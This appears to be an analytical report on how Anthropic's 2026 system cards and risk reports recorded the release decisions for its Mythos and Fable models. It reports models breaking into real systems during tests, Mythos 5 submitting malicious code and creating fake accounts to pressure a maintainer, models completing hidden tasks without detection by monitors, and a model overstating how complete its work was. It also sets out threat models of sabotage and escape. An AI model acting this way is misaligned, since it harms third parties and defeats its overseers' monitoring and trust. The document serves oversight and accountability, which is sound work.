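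Anthropic also renamed a section. In earlier cards, the section titled "Release decision process" explained how the company set a model's safety level. In this card, Anthropic calls the equivalent section "RSP risk assessment process" and uses the old title for the three pages in the introduction. A footnote explains that the model "has not been released" and that the assessment serves more than one release decision, since it also helps the company decide whether to continue training. The new name is more accurate, because the section in the Opus 4 card led only to safety levels.

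The first reason is less convincing. Two pages earlier, Anthropic had written that it "decided to release the model to a small number of partners". Whether this counted as a release affects what the company had to publish, and when. The policy requires Anthropic to explain changed risks when it "publicly" deploys a model, but does not define that word. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the company probably broke this rule. Some launch partners had been using the model for several weeks before April 7, and the post argues that there is no principled reason to count the 40 later organizations as the public but not the earlier ones.

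Anthropic could argue that neither group was the public, so the duty did not yet apply. It did not argue this in the card, where it cited the duty as a reason for the discussion and replaced "publicly deploy" with "release". The post discusses a second rule more tentatively. That rule gives Anthropic 30 days to publish after it determines that a model in internal use poses significant additional risks. Staff had been using Mythos Preview for 42 days, but the 30 days start only when Anthropic makes that determination, and the policy sets no deadline for making it.

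On May 26, Anthropic revised its approach to such updates on individual models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) followed on July 8. It was the fifth version in less than five months, so anyone comparing a card with the policy has to find the version in force when the card was published.

### A decision outside the written rule

In a footnote on page 13, Anthropic wrote that withholding the model from general release "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The company's main safety policy therefore did not require the clearest release decision in any of these cards.

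One reading is that the policy failed when it mattered. In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz found it alarming that the new version of the policy had missed the danger. When that version came out, he had complained that hacking was not one of its main categories, and he noted that Anthropic already knew about Mythos at the time. The card indicates that Anthropic knew then that the model was unusually capable, but it gives no date for when Anthropic discovered how well the model could hack. Anthropic had other warnings, though. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved nearly all the challenges in a standard hacking test before the new policy took effect, and OpenAI had included cybersecurity in its framework since 2023.

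The other reading is that the policy sets a minimum for different dangers, and Anthropic went beyond it by using its wider judgement for this one. The text of the policy supports this reading. Anthropic described the RSP as only one part of its approach to safety, concerned with harms such as threats to human existence or the destabilization of global systems. A wave of computer break-ins could be extremely damaging without being either. Version 3.1, which took effect five days before the card came out, also made explicit that Anthropic could hold back a model even when the policy did not require it. Anthropic said this had always been true and that it was clarifying the wording after comments from readers.

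The second reading fits the documents better, but the problem behind the first remains. No requirement in the policy led to the restriction, so none determines when Anthropic may lift it. Mowshowitz concluded that everything depends on trust, because the policy is unnecessary if a company will act sensibly and won't protect anyone if it won't. That goes too far, because outsiders can also hold a company to a written threshold. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework over GPT-5.3-Codex because the framework covered hacking. Nobody could have made the same complaint about the RSP if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview generally.

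Anthropic has another written policy that covers cyberattacks, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with California's SB 53. The footnote is only about the RSP, and the release section does not state whether the compliance framework called for the restriction. If it did, the decision was based on a written rule that California can enforce.

Adding hacking to the RSP might not have changed the outcome much either, because the third version contains few promises that could stop a release. The firmest are in an appendix on competitors, where Anthropic promises to delay in certain situations, for example if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That promise applies only to models that have crossed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview had not crossed it, so the promise did not apply.

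### Cost and computing capacity

Lee (2026), in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, described sceptics who wondered whether Anthropic had restricted the model because it couldn't handle the demand. Anthropic maintained that it had acted purely for safety.

The sceptics' best evidence came from a draft blog post about the model that Anthropic accidentally made public before the launch. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* quoted the draft, in which Anthropic called Mythos very expensive to run and said it would have to become "much more efficient before any general release". The article also reported that Anthropic's annualized sales had more than doubled to $19 billion in the first two months of 2026, and that its products had become less reliable as demand outgrew its servers.

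Some US officials had similar doubts. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, the White House opposed a plan to give about 70 more companies access, and officials including David Sacks, an adviser on AI, believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint," according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), but it was referring to adding more companies to the project. Serving the general public would take far more capacity, so the reply does not contradict the draft.

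Cost does not explain the form of the release, however. Anthropic could have handled a shortage of servers by charging a high price or keeping a waiting list. Instead, it chose organizations that maintain important software, gave them credits and limited them to security work. Outside testers also found evidence that the danger was real. They reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours, though they noted that the simulation lacked many real defences and that the model failed another simulation.

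Both reasons were probably real, and either might have been enough to prevent a general release in April. The card is consistent with this, since Anthropic wrote that its decision was "largely" due to the model's hacking ability. It did not give the other reasons, though it could have addressed cost in a sentence or two.

### Late discoveries and subjective judgements

At the end of the release section, Anthropic admitted that it had discovered oversights late in its testing that put it at risk of underestimating its models' abilities and relying too much on their written reasoning as a guide to their behaviour. Its judgements of those abilities depended increasingly on opinion rather than clear test results. It was not confident that it had found all such problems. It also called it "alarming" that the world seemed on track to build superhuman systems without stronger safety mechanisms across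 the industry.

Later pages contain likely examples of both oversights. A software error had limited how much text some models could process during the automated research tests, so Anthropic retested Opus 4.6 and reported that the new scores did not change its earlier conclusions. Separately, an incident could have influenced how Mythos Preview and other recent models use their written reasoning, and Anthropic left the details to another document.

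Judgement had largely replaced tests in the finding on automated research. Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview beat the thresholds on all its automated research tasks, so the tasks could no longer show that a model fell short. But in Anthropic's own table, the model scored 77% on the harder cases of the compiler-writing task, below the threshold of 90%.

Anthropic also surveyed 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it questioned the participants further, as they had for Opus 4.6, but this time it did not follow up.

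The main ground was everyday experience with the model. Based on conversations with employees and observation of their work, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer judged that the model was not close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic conceded that the basis for this judgment was "inherently difficult" to show and instead gave three examples of the model's failures. In one, the model finished a task and then ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeats of identical code, to try to get a lucky measurement.

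However, a new measurement showed that Anthropic's models had recently improved between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the company divided the two periods. The measurement used an index of ability that combined scores from many tests. The policy's threshold is met if AI doubles the rate of progress, so the measurement alone could not rule out that it had been met. Anthropic attributed the faster progress to advances by human researchers, whom it had interviewed. It called this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to support in public because the details were sensitive.

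Anthropic also calculated that the model would less than double the pace of research. Technical staff estimated that it made them about four times as productive, but research also depends on computing power. The conclusion depends on how strongly progress responds to researchers' output. If progress grows as a power of output, quadrupling output less than doubles progress only when the exponent is below 0.5. Anthropic thought a doubling would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed, which implies an exponent of about 0.19. It did not give the figure it had used, so readers can't judge how much room for error there was. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

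Two changes made the biology thresholds harder to reach. In one, which dates from the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic lowered the warning line in its virus-protocol trial from 4.5 critical failures to 1.8. The group using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, low enough to trigger the original warning but well above the new line. The Mythos Preview card's account of the trial does not mention the original line.

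Anthropic also changed how it read its policy. It acknowledged that on "a very literal reading", Mythos Preview already gave significant help to the expert-backed teams described in the threshold for new weapons, if only by making them more productive. But it argued that the threshold was meant for much greater help, comparable to constant access to a world-leading expert, which the model did not provide. More than a dozen specialists rated the model's help, and none chose the top rating. Anthropic said it would probably rewrite the threshold to match its intention, and revised it seven weeks later. The explanation is reasonable and Anthropic gave it openly, but the company judged the model by a standard it had not yet written into the policy.

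### The seven questions, asked of two decisions

| Question | Internal use, February 24 | Limited release, April 7 |
|---|---|---|
| What did Anthropic decide? | To open an early version to staff, including in tools that let it act on its own | To give partners access for cybersecurity only, with no general release |
| Who decided? | Research leadership reviewed the recommendation | "We" |
| Under which rule? | A new 24-hour review | Not the RSP, according to the footnote |
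| On what evidence? | About a dozen quick checks | Hacking tests, with details in a separate blog post |
| Against which alternatives? | Immediate access, as with earlier models | General release |
| Over which objections? | None recorded | None recorded |
| What would reopen it? | Nothing stated | No specific condition |

The card answers the first and fourth questions well for both decisions. It is less informative on the second than the Opus 4 card, which identified the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer as the people who set the safety level. In this card, Anthropic wrote that the officer makes the final determination of how a new model affects the risk assessment. The policy gives the CEO and the officer joint authority over risk reports and the deployment plans that follow from them. But the restriction did not come from the policy, so readers cannot assume that the same two people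 made it.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who worked on the card, later wrote in an exchange quoted by Mowshowitz that his early drafts had been blunter about how inadequate the company's safety processes would be for a superhuman system, and that with more time he would have pushed for different wording. He was discussing the card's text, not the release decision, but his remarks show that the published reasons for that decision were a compromise between colleagues.

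Anthropic wrote in the Mythos Preview system card that the card's findings would inform the release of future models and their safeguards. In the launch announcement, it said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but wanted its users to eventually be able to deploy models of that class safely. It named no test, safeguard or date for deciding when that would be possible. Two months later, it released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that its head of product management called "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

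## June to December 2026: separate risk reports and government intervention in releases

On June 9, 2026, two months after it withheld Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a slightly more capable model in two forms. The public version, Claude Fable 5, had extra safeguards that blocked work in dangerous fields such as hacking and biology. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, and only vetted partners could use it, beginning with the members of Project Glasswing.

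The card for the two models is 319 pages long, according to Bike4Mind's archive page, *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. Its table of contents has no section titled "Release decision process". The Mythos Preview card, published within the previous nine weeks, still had a three-page section with that title, and it was Anthropic's best use of the section. Between those two cards, Anthropic published cards for Claude Opus 4.7 on April 16 (232 pages, according to All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*) and Claude Opus 4.8 on May 28.

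Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 were below the automated research threshold because both were weaker than Mythos Preview, which it had already found to be below it. The inference is sound, but it depends on the finding for Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic had less confidence than in its finding for any earlier model. Anthropic could not use the same argument for Fable 5, which was stronger than Mythos Preview.

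### The grounds for releasing Fable 5

Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gave attackers no advantage over Opus 4.8, an older model that was already on sale. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a cybersecurity request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead on most of Anthropic's products. The classifiers triggered consistently in all the hacking tests, so Fable 5 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. The conclusion therefore depends on the classifiers continuing to work, and Anthropic judged that breaking them was "extremely difficult, though not impossible".

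In April, Anthropic had not said which safeguard would make a model of this class fit for general release. By June it had such a safeguard, but still gave no measure of how hard it had to be to break.

The card also helps answer whether the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote to comply with California law, had required it to restrict Mythos Preview in April. The framework has two tiers for hacking. Models in the lower tier give meaningful help with known techniques but need people to complete large operations, while models in the upper tier can run whole operations alone and develop new attack methods. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in the lower tier and wrote that it had "chosen" to add safeguards anyway. Mythos 5 equalled or beat Mythos Preview on Anthropic's hacking tests, so Mythos Preview was presumably in the lower tier too. If so, neither of Anthropic's written policies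 required the restriction in April or the extra hacking safeguards in June.

The biology findings were more worrying. In one exercise, six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against an invented strain of a fungus. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists, two of them world-leading, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

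Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for help with new biological weapons, while calling this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. The conclusion depended on the wording of the threshold. On May 26, two weeks before the launch, Anthropic changed the test from whether a model could significantly help expert-backed teams, as the April policy had it, to whether it could stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists. In the June card, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". On a literal reading of the April wording, that would come close to a finding that the model had crossed the threshold.

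Anthropic had announced in April that it would probably make this change, so it did not invent the new wording for Fable 5. It also added classifiers, which the threshold did not require, to restrict advanced biology research. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz described this as a pattern across the industry: he now expects developers to rewrite or get round a threshold when the model that crossed it seems harmless, and to add safeguards when a model is dangerous but has not crossed a threshold. He thought the results had been good so far, but wanted companies to honour their thresholds even when it seemed unnecessary, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons why a result shouldn't count.

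Anthropic acknowledged that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of reaching Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. It accepted this risk partly because it did not think such states were prioritizing the attempt, and partly because it did not rate the risk of such access higher than for other models on the market. The second reason resembles OpenAI's argument for gpt-oss, in which OpenAI measured the danger against what other developers had already released. Anthropic promised to discuss the remaining risk in a risk report to be published after the model went on sale.

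Anthropic wrote in the card that it had put the coverage and robustness of its classifiers first "in order to launch Fable more quickly", and would make them more precise afterwards. It could have launched later and blocked fewer harmless requests. Launching early with classifiers that blocked too much was still safer than launching early with ones that missed more attacks, because missed attacks could harm the public, while false alarms mainly inconvenience customers.

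### A safeguard revised after two days

Another new safeguard was meant to stop people using Fable 5 to build competing frontier models. Anthropic worried about speeding up developers whose models would pose similar risks without similar protections. It aimed the safeguard at narrow kinds of work, such as designing AI chips or the systems that train large models. The safeguard also serves Anthropic's commercial interest in holding back competitors.

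Anthropic wrote in the card published on launch day that this safeguard, unlike the ones for hacking and biology, would "not be visible to the user". A customer who received a poor answer could not have known whether the model had failed or Anthropic had limited it. On June 11, Anthropic changed the safeguard to work like the others, so that an Opus model takes over and the user can find out that it has.

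The changelog at the front of the card lists the sections Anthropic rewrote and a footnote it removed. Anthropic kept a description of the first version only in the discussion of the model's welfare, because the concerns recorded there were about that version. The changelog does not give the reason for the change, and a reader who wants the original wording has to find a copy saved before the revision.

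### The June 12 order

Bike4Mind recorded that Anthropic suspended access to both models on June 12, three days after their launch, following an export-control directive from the US government. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), the Commerce Department used its export powers to force the withdrawal. The models returned on July 1.

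Anthropic put a notice of the suspension on its launch post but not in the card's changelog, which has entries for June 11 and June 25. On June 25, while both models were still unavailable, Anthropic corrected a risk rating, a broken link and the description of a test. The introduction and risk summary of its next card in this series, published in September, don't mention the suspension either. The seventh question is what would reopen a release decision. A government order reopened the decision for Fable 5, but someone who had only the card would not learn that the release had been interrupted.

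Anthropic could have noted the export order in a dated line in the changelog without revealing anything that was not already on its website. There is a case for leaving the order out, since a card is about a model and the order may have little to do with the test results in the card. Anthropic may also have been unable to discuss the government's reasons.

OpenAI faced similar but milder pressure over GPT-5.6. Lawfare reported that the company at first limited the release at the government's request. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine top models for up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not require licensing, but Lawfare's analysis called the result a licensing system in practice.

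These two cases make the second question, who decided, harder to answer. OpenAI itself limited GPT-5.6, but at the request of a government that had just forced a competitor to withdraw two models. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework.

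### What moved to the risk reports

On September 1, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, again one model with two sets of safeguards. The card has more than 200 pages but no section on the release decision. Anthropic explained in the card that it now makes its whole argument about how dangerous its models are and how well the safeguards work in the periodic risk report, and uses each card to describe one model and how it changes that assessment.

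Separate risk reports avoid repetition, because models released a few weeks apart share most of their safeguards, and a full argument in every card would make new information hard to find. However, a card's conclusion may now depend on an argument published earlier about other models. Anthropic wrote that its cards also discuss "deployment decisions", but the September card mostly reports which safeguards the company applied.

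In its June card, Anthropic wrote that the Responsible Scaling Officer made the "ultimate determination" of how a new model affected the latest risk report. The equivalent passage in the September card replaces the officer with "we".

Anthropic's first risk report, published in February 2026, has an appendix listed in the table of contents only as "[Appendix redacted]". In its risk update on Mythos Preview that April, Anthropic said it removed text that might help someone misuse a model, or that was commercially sensitive and of too little public benefit to justify publishing. Anthropic's internal stress-testing team could read the removed passages. METR saw five such passages when it reviewed the February report's section on automated research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion.

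The next full report appeared on August 14. It runs to 186 pages and covers Anthropic's models and conduct up to July 15, so it omits Claude Opus 5, released later that month. Mowshowitz remarked that a month's gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an outside review of the report but had not done so.

### The August argument on misalignment

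The August report covers three dangers: misaligned models, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. It still does not cover hacking. The argument about misalignment is the most formal of the three and consists of eight numbered claims.

Anthropic counted a model's internal computation as misaligned if it could affect what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act). This narrow definition excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code. Anthropic then listed eight ways misalignment could lead to catastrophe. For example, a model could sabotage safety research, corrupt the training data of later models, or escape and run independently.

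It measured the risk as the expected catastrophic harm remaining after its safeguards are applied. For each type of misalignment, this is the probability that the misalignment exists, multiplied by the harm it would do and by the share of that harm the safeguards would fail to prevent.

| Type of misalignment | Probability and harm | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Known | It exists, but the expected harm is low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
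| Unknown, and present across many situations | Very unlikely to exist (Claim 3) | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, and appearing only in particular situations | The expected harm is low, with less confidence (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

Claims 7 and 8 cover what the table omits. Claim 7 is that the list of eight routes to catastrophe is sufficient, and Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately planted misalignment is low.

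Most of this depends on Claim 1, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be good at hiding what they do. If that is true, the absence of any sign of severe misalignment is good evidence that there is none. If the models can hide it, several estimates would be wrong at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of hidden misalignment across many situations is 1% and safeguards would miss 30% of the harm. The remaining risk is then 0.3% of the possible harm. If the model is good at hiding, the true figures might be 10% and 90%, which would make the remaining risk 9%, or 30 times as much. Anthropic acknowledged in the report that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

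Mowshowitz accepted Claim 1 for current models but found the evidence less convincing, because it came from tests, which a model with strong hidden abilities might recognize. He rejected Claim 6 because nobody will have taken steps against misalignment that has spread widely without being noticed. On Claim 7, he objected that dealing with eight dangers identified in advance is weak evidence about a danger nobody foresaw.

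Anthropic published Claude's own review of the report, which raised another of Mowshowitz's concerns, that a company can end up training its models toward whatever its alignment tests measure. Dissent from the product under assessment is strange, but it still belongs under the sixth question. It is also more than Anthropic published from its human critics in the Opus 4 card.

The formal structure makes it easier for critics to dispute specific claims. The Opus 4 card drew a general conclusion about alignment, and a critic could do little except disagree with it. With the August argument, a critic could accept Claims 2 to 4 and reject Claims 6 and 7, as Mowshowitz roughly did. However, Anthropic put no numbers on the three quantities, so readers can follow the argument but cannot check the result.

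The report also contains admissions that bear on earlier releases. Anthropic disclosed that it had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and that agents without restrictions or monitoring had had access to sensitive resources. It also disclosed that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons, the main protection against misuse that it announced with Claude Opus 4, had not covered some contractor chats. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the gap lasted eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. The danger was probably limited, because contractors are a much smaller group than the public and Anthropic knows more about them, but the system cards published during those months gave readers no reason to suspect the gap. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of risk reports but changed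 his mind because Anthropic voluntarily revealed so much in this one.

### From "very low" to "low"

In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as "very low", though higher than before Mythos Preview. The card's summary mistakenly gave the rating as "low" for the first 16 days, until Anthropic corrected this and other errors on June 25. Seven weeks later, Anthropic raised the rating itself to "low".

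The reason was a series of incidents, and the order of events matters:

- July 15: the period covered by the August report ended.
- July 30: Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests. An error in an outside company's test environment had left the models connected to the internet.
- August 4: the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5, which it had deliberately connected to the internet for a test, had taken a series of unauthorized actions there.
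- August 14: Anthropic published the report with the higher rating.
- August 31: in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it was still analysing both sets of incidents in depth.
- September 1: Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

The models in these incidents ran without their usual hacking safeguards, as such tests require. In the institute's test, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, according to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026).

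Anthropic raised the rating to reflect its greater uncertainty, "even though we believed our arguments likely still supported a lower risk designation". This was a sensible response to surprising news. Mowshowitz agreed with the new rating but noticed that the argument had never supported the old rating. Claim 8 of the argument puts the risk from deliberately planted misalignment at "low", and the overall risk can't be lower than the risk from any one source.

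He also thought the incidents damaged Claim 5, which assumes that Anthropic would probably catch a model that repeatedly tried to do harm. The company had found the break-ins only after events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past tests. A letter from U.S. Rep. Casar's office listed questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, including whether the three incidents found among 141,006 test runs were the only ones, and how one model had tried to obtain money.

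Anthropic stated the change of rating in the summary of the September card, then checked whether Mythos 5.1 affected the claims. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 was the first model to outdo Mythos Preview at carrying out hidden tasks undetected. It succeeded 22% of the time without reasoning first and 13.9% with reasoning, against 15% for Mythos Preview under the monitoring in use that spring. Anthropic had since strengthened its monitoring, and judged that Claim 1 was not significantly weaker. It also acknowledged that staff had used Mythos 5.1 for less time than they had used Mythos 5 before the August report, which somewhat weakened the evidence for parts of Claims 3 and 4. It concluded that none of this implied a significant increase in risk, so the rating "remains low".

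Anthropic had already raised the rating in August, between two releases, and the only requirement for the new model in September was that it not raise the rating again. In the update, Anthropic does not give a rating at which it would have delayed the launch, or explain why it launched the model before it had finished analysing the incidents.

Anthropic could have defended the timing of Mythos 5.1's release in its update on alignment risk. Mythos 5 was already in use, and Mythos 5.1 did somewhat better on Anthropic's broad test of misaligned behaviour, so a delay would have left customers with the model that did worse on that test. The system card contains the evidence for this argument, but the update doesn't use it.

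### The other judgements in the September card

Anthropic again based its assessment of automated research mainly on staff's daily experience with the model. It had stopped running its old automated tests, as it had expected to. Staff found that Mythos 5.1 often stated easily checked guesses as facts, exaggerated how complete its work was and ignored important instructions.

However, a new test, CoBench, did have a stated threshold. It puts a model in a past state of Anthropic's own systems, where it must find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score at least 85%. Mowshowitz quotes scores from the August report of 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for the company's best internal model. Mythos 5.1 scored between Mythos 5 and Opus 5. Readers can again see whether a later model passes or fails, which the staff surveys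 did not allow.

The card also revises a worry from April, when Anthropic's index of ability showed its models improving much faster than before. With several more models to compare, Anthropic now interprets the rise as a single jump at Mythos Preview, after which progress continued at roughly the old rate. The scores fit this, but their margins of error are wide. Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0, with a range of 158.2 to 169.0, which includes Mythos 5's score of 159.5. In the August report, Anthropic had also said it was seeing early signs of possible acceleration, and it redacted many of the measurements.

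Anthropic now draws a weaker conclusion from high scores on two virology tasks. In the Opus 4 card, a score above 80% on either task was supposed to show that a model had the ability that called for ASL-3 safeguards. Mythos 5.1 scored 81% and 87%, but Anthropic calls a score above 80% "notable" and concluded that the model's abilities "may cross" the threshold for known weapons. The change has no practical effect because the safeguards are in place either way, and Anthropic says it spends less effort on whether a model has crossed a threshold once the matching safeguards exist. However, it does not point out the change in the Mythos 5.1 card.

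Putting the grounds for these releases together now takes several documents:

| What a reader wants to know | Where Anthropic put it |
|---|---|
| Why Fable 5 would not help hackers more than an older model | The system card |
| Why it added classifiers for hacking, biology and chemistry | The launch post |
| Why misaligned models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe | The risk report, with updates in the cards |
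| Whether AI is speeding up its own research | The risk report, partly redacted |
| How it gathers outside experts' advice | The Frontier Compliance Framework |
| That the government had interrupted the release | A notice on the launch post |

### A model without a card

The August report also records a decision not to release a model. Anthropic had an internal model, which it called Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had no plans to offer it to the public. Mowshowitz suggested as possible reasons that the model might be specialized for internal work or too dangerous to release, or that Anthropic might not want to speed up other developers.

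Anthropic published a full card for Mythos Preview even though it withheld the model from general release. Cards now accompany releases, so a model that stays inside the company is covered only in the risk report. Without that coverage, the public might not know that Model 2 exists. But the report came out a month after the end of the period it covered, and Anthropic's staff could have been using such a model for months before anyone outside the company heard of it.

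### Other developers and later releases

OpenAI still published much shorter cards than Anthropic. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz called the GPT-5.5 card "stingy" after reading the cards for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, although he thought the model unlikely to pose big new risks. But length is a poor guide to what a card records about a decision. The GPT-4o card named the body that recommended the model's risk scores, while Anthropic's card of September 2026, at more than 200 pages, did not name the officer who settled its risk assessment.

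Anthropic kept the divided release for its next model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) announced that Fable 5.2 was generally available with strong safeguards for hacking and biology, and that organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research could apply for Mythos 5.2. The restriction, which had looked exceptional in April, had become a standing arrangement, and an application process had replaced the hand-picked list.

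### Evaluators inside the companies

Both 2026 cards quote METR's findings on automated research, and the quotations show how much an outside tester depended on the company. For Mythos 5, METR wrote that its tests could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities and that a more confident assessment would need more time, tests and information. Anthropic summarized the result as consistent with its own conclusion. The summary is accurate, because METR thought the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it is more reassuring than METR's findings.

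METR had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1 and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. It reached a similar conclusion, and suspected that Anthropic's employees had overestimated their productivity gain in April, when they reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. METR said its work was not meant to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold. Anthropic says outside testers' input contributes to its launch decisions, but it did not say what METR's input contributed to this one.

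In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like that of its own employees. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed a month later with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI says the groups publish independently, but it can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

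Evaluators who work inside a company can learn things that an outside tester with ten days of access cannot, such as whether employees objected to a launch or whether the company set the date before the tests were complete. An embedded evaluator could have put the facts about GPT-4o's compressed tests in a signed report. The arrangement's value will depend on what the companies redact, and on whether the evaluators report how the company reached its decisions as well as what the models can do.

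Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that such evaluators should be compulsory. He opposes a general pause, but proposed that the government should be able to block risky training, and that a company with a much stronger model should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. The review of Mythos Preview before staff could use it widely had taken 24 hours.

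The wait would apply to a choice that companies make before any release. Cards cover this choice poorly or, as with Model 2, not at all.

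## Measuring what cards record, and the dispute over what they should record

One way to measure how much of a card concerns the release decision is to count the pages under a heading about that decision and divide by the length of the card. A page counts if any part of the section falls on it. Three of Anthropic's cards give these results:

| Card | Pages under the heading | Length | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
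| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 3 | About 124 | 2.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 | About 245 | 1.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 0 | More than 200 | 0% |

The section's share of the card halved between the first two cards because the card doubled in length while the section stayed at three pages. Anthropic then dropped the section, although it had written in the Mythos Preview card that it "always" includes one.

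A low share isn't a fault in itself, because three good pages could answer all seven questions. The 1978 environmental rules also asked for a short record next to a long study. The share is more useful as a rough guide to how hard the answers are to find. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a reviewer who reads the card of each major new model admitted that, at 319 pages, you have to "skip over various things".

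The count is also wrong in places. Opus 4 ranks highest, although the three pages counted lead only to a safety level, whereas Anthropic stated a release decision in the Mythos Preview card. Fable 5.1 scores zero, although Anthropic explained one release choice in the card's summary. Because the model was better at hacking, the company "opted for a wider safety margin" and accepted that its classifiers would block some harmless requests. A card may also rely on an earlier one. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards for a small upgrade to Opus 4, and its *Claude 4.1 System Card* refers readers to the earlier card for the reasons.

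### Counting the tests that led to a conclusion

The main objection to counting pages is that test results are also grounds for the release decision. In the Opus 4 card, the biology tests fill 12 pages (93 to 104), far from the section on the decision. Including them raises the share of the card's pages that give grounds from 2.4% to about 12%.

The objection is right about some of the results. A score becomes grounds when the developer states what it concluded from it. So a second count asks how many of the reported evaluations the developer tied, in the text, to a conclusion about the release. Anthropic reported ten evaluations in those 12 pages. Going only by what it wrote under each evaluation's own heading, they sort like this:

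| What Anthropic concluded from the result | Evaluations | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to release the model | None | 0 |
| Whether the release needed stricter safeguards | The planning trial and two rounds of expert red teaming | 3 |
| How able the model was, or how it compared with the test's own line | Virology tasks, weapons knowledge, creative biology, computational biology | 4 |
| Little beyond the score | Virology questions with images, virus DNA design, laboratory skills | 3 |

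The planning trial is the clearest case, because Anthropic drew its conclusion about ASL-3 directly from the score. In one round of red teaming, Deloitte's staff assessed whether deploying the model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk. In the other, a bioengineering expert spent two days assessing whether deploying it would help other experts develop new threats, and found it about as capable as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was far from the ASL-4 threshold.

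Some of the sorting is debatable, and a generous reader could move the creative biology test up a row. On its questions, which concern unusual ways of engineering harmless organisms, Opus 4 averaged 0.45 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 0.41. Anthropic called this weak evidence against a large jump in ability, but did not treat the test as a strong reason to rule out ASL-4, because models can cross a threshold unnoticed through a series of small gains.

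A more generous rule would change the count much more. A few pages earlier, Anthropic summarized its biology results for Opus 4 in general terms and cited them together as the reason it could not rule out ASL-3. Crediting every test behind that summary would bring the count close to ten. But the summary doesn't show which tests mattered, and the paragraphs on Opus 4 don't mention the planning trial. The card therefore contains more grounds than the page count suggests, but far fewer than the number of tests suggests.

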